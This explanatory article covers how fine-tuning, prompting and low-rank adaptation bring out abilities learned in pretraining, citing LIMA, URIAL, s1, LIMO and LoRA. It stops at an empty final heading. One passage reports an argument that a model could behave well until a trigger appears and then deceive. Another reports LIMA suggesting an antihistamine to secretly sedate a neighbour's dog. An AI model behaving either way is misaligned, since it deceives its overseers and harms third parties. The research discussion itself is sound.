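# Pretraining and adaptation: how small amounts of later training bring out abilities a model already has

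## What are pretraining and adaptation, and when is an ability called latent?

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text by training on a very large, general collection of web pages, papers, computer code and other writing. Adaptation is everything people do afterwards to make the network perform a task or behave in a given way, whether they train it further, edit it, or only word their requests differently. Adaptation normally uses a small fraction of the data used in pretraining, yet it can turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers disagree about how much of what the adapted model can do was already there before adaptation.

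### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

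The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For one token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. With logarithms in base 2, a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, a token given 1/8 has a loss of three bits, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a token's loss is also its code length, the number of bits needed to store it with the model's predictions as the code, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Perplexity, a common term in the field, is the loss on an exponential scale.

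Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining is central to modern AI, and that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these figures for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Pretraining is still improving, so some of the abilities credited to a new model's later training may come from a better base model.

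A base model is the model after pretraining. It only continues text, and on the web a question may be followed by another question, as on an exam sheet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a certain list did in a short program, it produced four multiple-choice options and chose none. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time.

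### Ways of adapting a base model

The lightest method changes only the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and not the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which add one worked example, and few-shot prompts, which typically add 10 to 100. A prompt can also use a template, which adds no examples but wraps the question in fixed wording, such as a sentence introducing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and used another model to judge whether each response answered the question or only continued the text. With a suitable template, the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often.

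Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and people can often rank answers more easily than compose them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback exploits this. Contractors in the same project ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair in which the contractors preferred response a to response b, training reduces

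−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The team then trained the language model to write responses that score highly, less a penalty that grows as its probabilities drift away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program marks each one, say 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if not. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight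 are wrong, every mark equals the average, so every score is 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that a base model that never samples a correct answer gives this kind of training no signal to improve it.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and these later stages, which are together called post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats hearsay that the word came from an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024, and notes that it has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes it as a phase of intermediate length that uses more specialised data than pretraining, often code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, mixed with some of the general corpus.

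The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for Olmo 3, so the sizes of the stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The reasoning version then went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine more, though the team ran each post-training stage several times to tune its settings.

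The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training, and still calls the result a base model. So when someone reports that an ability "was already in the base model", that model may have been trained on a good deal of text that looks like adaptation data.

### How the practice developed

The methods above arrived over several years, and Brown and colleagues outline the early part. Researchers first pretrained only word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, and fed them into a network designed for one task, such as translation or question answering. Later they pretrained deeper representations but still attached them to task-specific networks. In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder (ULMFiT), OpenAI (GPT-1) and Google (BERT) instead pretrained a whole network and then fine-tuned that same network for each task.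 BERT learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Each new task still needed its own labelled data, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, loosened that requirement in 2020. Its developers described tasks in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of fine-tuned systems working under the same conditions.

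Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback. Their contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one such unit is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second). The supervised stage for the full-sized model took 4.9, and the version with reinforcement learning took 60, under 2% of the computation used in pretraining.

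The comparison is limited evidence about ability. Contractors judged which response they preferred, on prompts of the kind OpenAI's customers sent, and a base model that answers a request with more requests loses whatever its abilities. Between models of equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt, so some of the gap closed without any further training. The feedback training lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text back in reduced the losses, but the tuned model still trailed GPT-3 in reading comprehension and translation.

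### Latent abilities and absent ones

Suppose someone types "What is 17 + 25?" into a base model. Because worksheets are common on the web, the model may well continue with "What is 31 + 46?" and a few more sums, which a grader would mark wrong. If the person then puts two solved sums before the question, each written as a question and its answer, the model continues with 42. The two examples showed the model what format to follow, but they cannot have taught it to add, so that ability was already in the weights.

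A latent capability is one that a model does not show by default but does show after an intervention too small to have taught it. Bringing it out is called elicitation. Donoway and colleagues make a similar informal distinction. Fine-tuning elicits when it surfaces structure the model already had, and teaches when it adds predictive structure the model lacked. They point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and that a single example may be enough to show which kind of reply is expected.

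The format of a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, 61.6% with four worked examples, and 69.0% with the bare question and no template. The weights were identical each time. A tester who had tried only the DeepSeek template would have concluded that the model could do no mathematics. Qwen is an unusual base model, however, because its pretraining included question-and-answer data made for chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why it answers so readily without a template.

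Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same before adaptation, since a model that lacks the ability also scores zero. GPT-3's results on word puzzles show how little we can infer from the starting score. Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words in various ways and asked the model to recover the originals.

| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
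|---|---|---|---|
| Remove characters inserted between letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Solve an anagram with only first and last letters fixed | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 fails at nearly every task in the table. With a hundred, it solves most of the insertion puzzles but still cannot reverse a word. These results don't establish that the first ability was latent or that the second was absent. Brown and colleagues thought the model really was learning the puzzles from the prompt, since such artificial strings seldom occur in ordinary text. But they conceded that they could not tell, in general, whether examples in a prompt teach a task or help the model recognise one from pretraining. They expected the answer to vary by task,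 from translation, which is plainly learned in pretraining, to the use of invented words, which is more likely to be learned from the prompt. Fine-tuning might have brought out reversal even though a hundred examples did not.

This definition depends on judging when training is "too small to have taught it". Two solved sums are clearly too few to teach addition, but it is harder to judge a hundred puzzles, a thousand training examples or a week of reinforcement learning. Researchers have proposed formal measures, in bits, to replace this guesswork.

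### Cheapness, ability and control

People tend to conclude from results like InstructGPT's that adaptation takes little training, that it adds no ability, and that whoever adapts a model controls it. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The size of an adaptation can be measured in more than one way. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort earlier arguments by whether they rest on the number of training examples, the number of weights that have to change, or the fact that a prompt can do the job with no training. An adaptation can be small by one measure and large by another. Olmo 3's post-training, for example, took nine days on a large cluster, which was a small share of the whole project but far more than a hobbyist could pay for.

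Adaptation takes little training, but that doesn't prove it adds no ability, because a short course of training might still teach a model something new. The strong version of the claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Recent figures fit poorly with this hypothesis. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated in November 2026 how fast openly published reasoning models improve when their base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Something besides better text prediction is evidently raising scores, but the scores alone can't show whether it is new ability or more skilful elicitation of existing ability. Ivanov also doubts that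 the figure applies to the leading closed models.

The people who tuned InstructGPT had only partial control over its behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They also listed the base model and its training data among the things that determine the final behaviour, and the contractors had no say over those. Users' prompts affected the output too. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced text much more toxic than GPT-3's, because its training had made it better at doing what the prompt asked.

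## How few examples does it take to adapt a pretrained model?

InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with written answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A year later, a team based mainly at Meta fine-tuned a pretrained model on exactly 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *LIMA*). Other researchers have since gotten models to follow instructions with fewer examples or none, and have tried similarly small datasets for mathematical reasoning.

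### LIMA's thousand examples

The team wanted varied questions, with answers in one consistent style. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, choosing highly rated questions with their top answers. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, with the title as the prompt, and 150 were pieces such as love poems and short science fiction from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Team members wrote 200 more prompts themselves and answered them in the tone of a helpful assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The last 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising.

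The starting model was the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that it was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. LIMA's examples came to about 750,000 tokens, so pretraining used nearly 1.9 million tokens for each token of tuning data. Zhou and colleagues trained on the examples repeatedly and kept a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass. Even if every pass counts as new data, the ratio is still at least about 190,000 to one.

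Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts, choosing the better response or marking neither as significantly better. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Google Bard's on 58%, and on 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response on the other 57%. The comparison used the products available in April 2023. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team had tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

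LIMA was less reliable than those products. Of 50 responses graded by hand, half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. One prompt asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep without anyone noticing, and LIMA suggested an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it. LIMA also stopped following the user's prompts within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

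Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use when talking to people. They predicted that if tuning mostly teaches a style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. They took their results as strong support for the hypothesis.

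LIMA supports that prediction fairly well for everyday requests, though a thousand good examples might also teach a new skill. A smaller experiment by the same team gives evidence more specific to style. They tuned LLaMA models with 7 billion weights on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness. Using up to sixteen times as much data did not improve the grades, but filtering the answers for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped. We would expect this pattern if the examples mainly convey how an answer should look, because a model can learn that quickly and then gains little from more examples of the same kind.

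Careful selection may matter less than LIMA suggested. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, acting as judges, consistently preferred these models to ones tuned on carefully selected data, including LIMA's. However, judges of overall quality may favor longer responses. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) suspected this bias in earlier evaluations.

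As with InstructGPT, preference is a poor measure of ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a Llama-3 model tuned on LIMA's data won more comparisons on school mathematics than one tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems, even though it got many of the answers wrong. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, similarly criticizes Zhou and colleagues for publishing no benchmark scores. It also argues that a small set of helpful answers can't rule out deception. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them dishonest, and the answers fit a deceptive writer who behaves until some trigger appears as well as they fit an honest one. The post concedes that its disagreement with LIMA depends on what counts as "sufficiently" tuned, since an assistant that responds safely 80% of the time may meet one standard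 and fail another.

### Prompts alone, and answers without questions

Lin and colleagues adapted base models without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every request. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers begin by engaging with the question, use numbered points where useful, and end with a short summary. The third answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea, and suggests something better.

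Lin and colleagues tested URIAL by having OpenAI's models grade responses to 1,000 requests, on a scale from 1 to 5, for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the 4.47 of Meta's tuned version. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their developers' tuned versions did, with Mistral-7B at 4.63 against 4.44 and Llama-2-70B at 4.74 against 4.67. A different set of three examples worked just as well on Mistral. The open models remained weak at mathematics and coding with or without URIAL, and the researchers say those tasks may still need tuning.

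They also looked for the places where tuning changes what a model writes. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and everything written so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. For example, if the tuned model's answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model gets the question and those words, and predicts the next one.

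Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same first choice of next token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the larger disagreements were over words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The models usually agreed on words that carried the facts of an answer. They differed most near the beginning of an answer and less as it went on.

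This is good evidence that the facts in these answers came from the base model, but weaker evidence that tuning does little. At every step the base model is given the text the tuned model has written so far, including an opening the base model would probably not have produced. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, add that a small number of changes can still be hard to find. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which 5% to change, and to what, could account for most of the strong program's advantage. At the rate Lin and colleagues measured, the two models would differ on about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer.

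Hewitt and colleagues tested how simple the change could be by fine-tuning models on LIMA's answers with the questions removed, a method they call response tuning. This training gives examples of good answers without showing which question each one answers. They compared the result with a model tuned normally on both questions and answers, using an AI judge and a measure that corrects for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Llama-2-7B's win rate was 43.3% after response tuning and 2.4% with no tuning.

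The model must have been able to match answers to questions before this training, since the training data didn't pair them. The team's second test supports this by checking whether a model gave an instruction's real answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction. The untuned Llama did so 80.4% of the time and the normally tuned one 77.4%. A base model can thus match answers to instructions, but it gives some other kind of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer.

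Hewitt and colleagues addressed two possible objections. The first is that an answer can reveal its question by restating it. Fewer than a tenth of LIMA's answers do this, and rewriting those answers made almost no difference. The second is that Llama's pretraining data might have contained instructions with answers. The team therefore repeated the experiment on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included such data, and got a win rate of 43.7%.

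Examples of good general answers were also unnecessary. Llama won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests after tuning on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title, and 23.7% after tuning on 1,000 school mathematics problems. After tuning on 1,000 chess games, it won 2.1%, no better than the untuned model, and answered almost everything with chess moves.

Finally, the team left Llama's weights alone and wrote three rules by hand. One makes the end of the answer more probable as the answer gets longer, another discourages repeated tokens, and the last raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. The rules combine with the model by multiplication:

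p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is a candidate for the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model considers two tokens equally likely and no others possible, and the rules favour the first by nine to one, the first gets a probability of 90%. With these rules Llama won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on poems or mathematics. The rules contain no facts and no instructions for any task. People did choose the 15 tokens and adjust the weights by trial and error on a set of test prompts, and three answers that the team published at random were coherent but included only one good one.

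Together, these experiments provide strong evidence that the base models could already relate questions to answers, but less evidence about skills on which base models score badly however they are prompted.

### Reasoning from about a thousand worked solutions

Competition mathematics is a harder test of the same idea. In early 2025, two projects each fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a small set of problems with long written solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 problems, and *LIMO* (2025) used 817.

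The s1 team started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and a solution for each. The team removed badly formatted items, then every question that either of two Qwen models, including the one it was about to tune, could already answer. It drew problems across 50 subject areas from the remaining 24,496 questions, favouring those with long solutions. A small set from sources the team already trusted skipped the later filters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

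LIMO gathered its solutions from more varied sources. Some were official solutions, some were written by human experts, and others were written by several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model itself. LIMO kept those with correct answers, then selected the ones that were well organised, explained the steps and included frequent checks of the work.

The main test was AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers. MATH500 has easier competition problems, and GPQA has doctoral-level science questions.

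| | Muennighoff and colleagues | *LIMO* |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 817 |
| Writers of the solutions | Gemini | People and several models |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 26.7%, 50.0% | 16.5%, 57.1% |
| MATH500, before and after | 84.0%, 92.6% | 79.4%, 94.8% |
| GPQA, before and after | 49.0%, 56.6% | 48.0%, 66.7% |

Both projects began with the same model, but the AIME scores they report for it before tuning differ by ten points. The s1 team took the model's single most probable answer to each problem, while the LIMO team drew 16 answers with some randomness and averaged the results. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences in score mean little. The rise after tuning is far too large to be explained by such differences.

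Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score further without more training, using a technique called budget forcing. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, then an end marker, then its answer. Budget forcing blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model has to continue thinking. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it rechecked the word and found three. Budget forcing brought the AIME score to 56.7%, with two more problems solved. The gains levelled off after about six interruptions, and too many could send the model into loops.

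LIMO's 817 examples produced better results than two much larger datasets. Before tuning, the same Qwen model averaged 49.9% over ten tests. The LIMO team found that this average rose to 72.8% after tuning on the 817 examples and to 58.3% after tuning on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, whose solutions DeepSeek-R1 had written, but fell to 32.3% after tuning on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath. The style of the solutions also mattered. When the team sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades, the model trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst, whose solutions listed steps with little explanation and rarely included checks.

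### The starting model

*LIMO* attributes its result to the relevant knowledge the model gained in pretraining and to examples that show it how to use that knowledge. To test the role of pretraining, the team tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of weights as the newer model, but Alibaba pretrained the newer model on better data, especially in mathematics and code. After identical tuning, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME and the newer one scored 57.1%. On MATH500, the scores were 60.4% and 94.8%.

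The same 817 solutions were therefore far from enough for a weaker pretrained model. URIAL had a milder version of this problem: it beat the developers' own tuning on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B but not on the weaker Llama-2-7B. The number of examples needed depends on the model as well as the task, and a result for one model may not hold for another with the same specifications.

The newer model's solutions before and after tuning suggest a reason. Before tuning, it left false statements uncorrected. After tuning, it checked its own statements and wrote more when working on difficult equations. In one solution it wrote that 24 minutes is 0.4 hours, expressed doubt, and recalculated to confirm it. A few hundred solutions can plausibly demonstrate how to check a calculation. But checking helps only if the model can recognise a mistake and apply a correct method instead, and 817 solutions cannot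 cover much of competition mathematics. On this account, the examples teach the model to check its work using mathematics it learned in pretraining.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining. Alibaba had post-trained both models, as "Chat" and "Instruct" in their names indicate, and may have improved its post-training between versions too.

### Predicting how many examples a task needs

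Developers usually learn how many examples a task needs by paying for more and more of them. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) measured how much this number varies by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. Most of the tasks were classification or question answering.

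Scores on some tasks improved with only 50 examples. Scores on others barely changed until the dataset reached a certain size, then rose sharply. Most levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The untuned model's score was a poor predictor of how much data a task needed, since tasks with similar starting scores could need very different amounts.

Je and Raffel summarise each task by the area under its learning curve. They set the untuned model's accuracy to 0 and the best attainable accuracy, usually the human level, to 1. An area near 1 means that a few examples get most of the gain. They place dataset sizes on a logarithmic scale and approximate the curve by

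f(n) = nᵖ, with p = (1 − A)/A,

where A is the area and n runs from 0 to 1 along that scale. If A is 0.5, the curve is a straight line, and half of the possible gain arrives at roughly 70 examples. If A is 0.25, p is 3 and the same gain takes about 860.

To estimate A without all that training, they run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, pick the tenth it is least confident about, and have people label 32 of those. For each labelled example, they compute the gradient, which is the direction to move the weights to improve the model's answer. They then measure how similar these directions are. A small dataset should be enough if they are similar, because one adjustment then helps with many examples at once, whereas conflicting directions mean the model has to handle many different cases.

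The predicted areas were off by 8.6% on average, and the method typically saved hundreds of unnecessary labels per task. Agreement between gradients had a correlation of 0.675 with the measured area, which is useful for planning but far from exact. On the tasks where performance stays flat and then jumps, a tester looking for latent abilities who stopped at 100 examples would wrongly conclude that tuning doesn't help.

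### Do few examples mean that nothing new was learned?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained so much reasoning that their 1,000 examples only had to activate an ability the model already had. They call this a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable guess, but the small number of examples is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

The number of examples doesn't show how much each one contains. LIMO's training allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, so its 817 solutions could contain up to 13 million tokens, many times the text in LIMA. That is still tiny compared with any pretraining corpus, but it could be enough to show a model how to do something. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of bits partly for this reason.

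The s1 result also depended on how the team chose its thousand examples from a pool of about 59,000. Training on 1,000 chosen at random gave an AIME score of 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject gave 26.7%, the same as before any tuning. If any thousand examples could bring out the ability, these sets should have done about as well as the selected one, which gave 50.0%. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which is not a clear improvement, and took more than fifty times as much computation. So a small set can replace a large one, but only after someone has built the large one and knows what to select from it.

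Researchers also disagree on what to look for in training examples. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compares LIMO's data with OpenThoughts data, which it labels low quality, on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. In four test settings, the model averaged between 54% and 62% with LIMO's data and about 68% with the OpenThoughts data. This reverses LIMO's ranking of the two sources.

A more serious difficulty is that stronger models wrote many of the solutions. Gemini wrote all of s1's, and the tuned model scored 56.7% on AIME, close to Gemini's 60.0%. DeepSeek had produced R1 with reinforcement learning on millions of samples, and a model trained on R1's solutions may pick up some of what R1 gained from that training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the s1 team's next version, which replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. Muennighoff and colleagues call the result a better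 model. The number of examples did not change, so the improvement must have come from the content of the new solutions.

Training on more examples from a strong teacher also improves results. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-weight model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

In s1, however, only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct by the team's own grading. The team kept the wrong ones on purpose because it wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. A model could hardly have learned its mathematics from solutions that were nearly half wrong, so it probably knew the mathematics already. It is less clear where the model got its habit of working at length and checking its work. The untuned model rarely did this, and the examples were full of it. The results fit equally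 well with the model already having the habit but not using it, or learning it from its teacher. A cleaner test would train the model only on solutions it had written itself. LIMO included some of those, but mixed them with solutions from people and stronger models.

Pretraining may also have included similar material. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of LIMA's 1,000 examples, and Touvron and colleagues had included its 28 largest sites in LLaMA's pretraining data, with the answers to each question sorted by score. LLaMA had therefore been trained on many questions followed by well-regarded answers, possibly including some of the pages used in LIMA. This supports the claim that the ability was already present, but the explanation is more ordinary, because the model had already been trained on something close to the task.

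A model might do well on the reasoning tests because it remembers the problems. The s1 team removed training questions that shared a run of eight words with a test question, but this does not catch rephrased problems, and the team had no control over Qwen's pretraining data. A new exam is a better check. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code repository, reported a score of 44.6% on AIME 2025 soon after the competition. This is lower than the 57.1% on the 2024 problems, though the two exams may differ in difficulty. It is still well above what a model would be likely to score from memory of old problems alone.

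*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the s1 work again without the earlier caution, describing the result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights". *LIMO* and Muennighoff and colleagues both call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their base model, but it had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning brought out by the thousand examples came from that stage or from pretraining.

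## How little of the network has to change?

Fine-tuning can normally change every weight in a model, even when the dataset is tiny. Researchers test how much of the model has to change by letting training adjust only a small set of numbers, then shrinking the set until performance drops. In one recent case, adjusting 13 numbers was enough to make a model better at mathematics.

### Training in a random subspace

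A model's weights can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and fine-tuning as moving that point. Chunyuan Li and colleagues, in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), allowed the point to move only along a few randomly chosen directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. In its simplest form, the new weights are

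θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers that start at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix that turns those d numbers into a change to the whole network. If d is 2, training can only mix two random changes in different proportions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that works well enough. By convention this means reaching 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, so if full fine-tuning gets 85%, the target is 76.5%.

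RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT-Base, a smaller and earlier model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. Across more than a dozen pretrained models, larger ones generally needed fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although pretraining did not include those tasks.

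The 90% target is easier to reach than it sounds. Random guessing gets about half the answers right on a balanced yes-or-no task, so 90% of the final score can be much less than 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. A low dimension is also possible without pretraining, because some problems are easy to solve in a few dimensions. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes randomly initialised networks that learned to solve a physics equation and reached the same loss in 10 random dimensions as with all their weights free, only more slowly. The drop in dimension during RoBERTa's pretraining is therefore better evidence than any single count, because the tasks stayed the same and only the pretraining changed.

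### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, drew on this work for what has become the most widely used method of cheap fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, A is a single row of 4,096 numbers and B is a single column of 4,096, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as W contains. At rank 16, it adjusts 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

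For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + B(Ax). At rank 1, Ax is a single number that measures how strongly the input points in one direction. The layer adds B, multiplied by that number, to its output. A rank-1 adapter can thus respond to only one feature of its input, and in only one way, but it does so at every token. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

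BA is a full matrix of 16.8 million entries, so even a rank-1 adapter can change every weight in W. The adapter is small because those changes cannot vary independently. A sparse edit, by contrast, changes only a few weights.

Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide. In one configuration, the file they stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

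### Ten parameters, or thirteen

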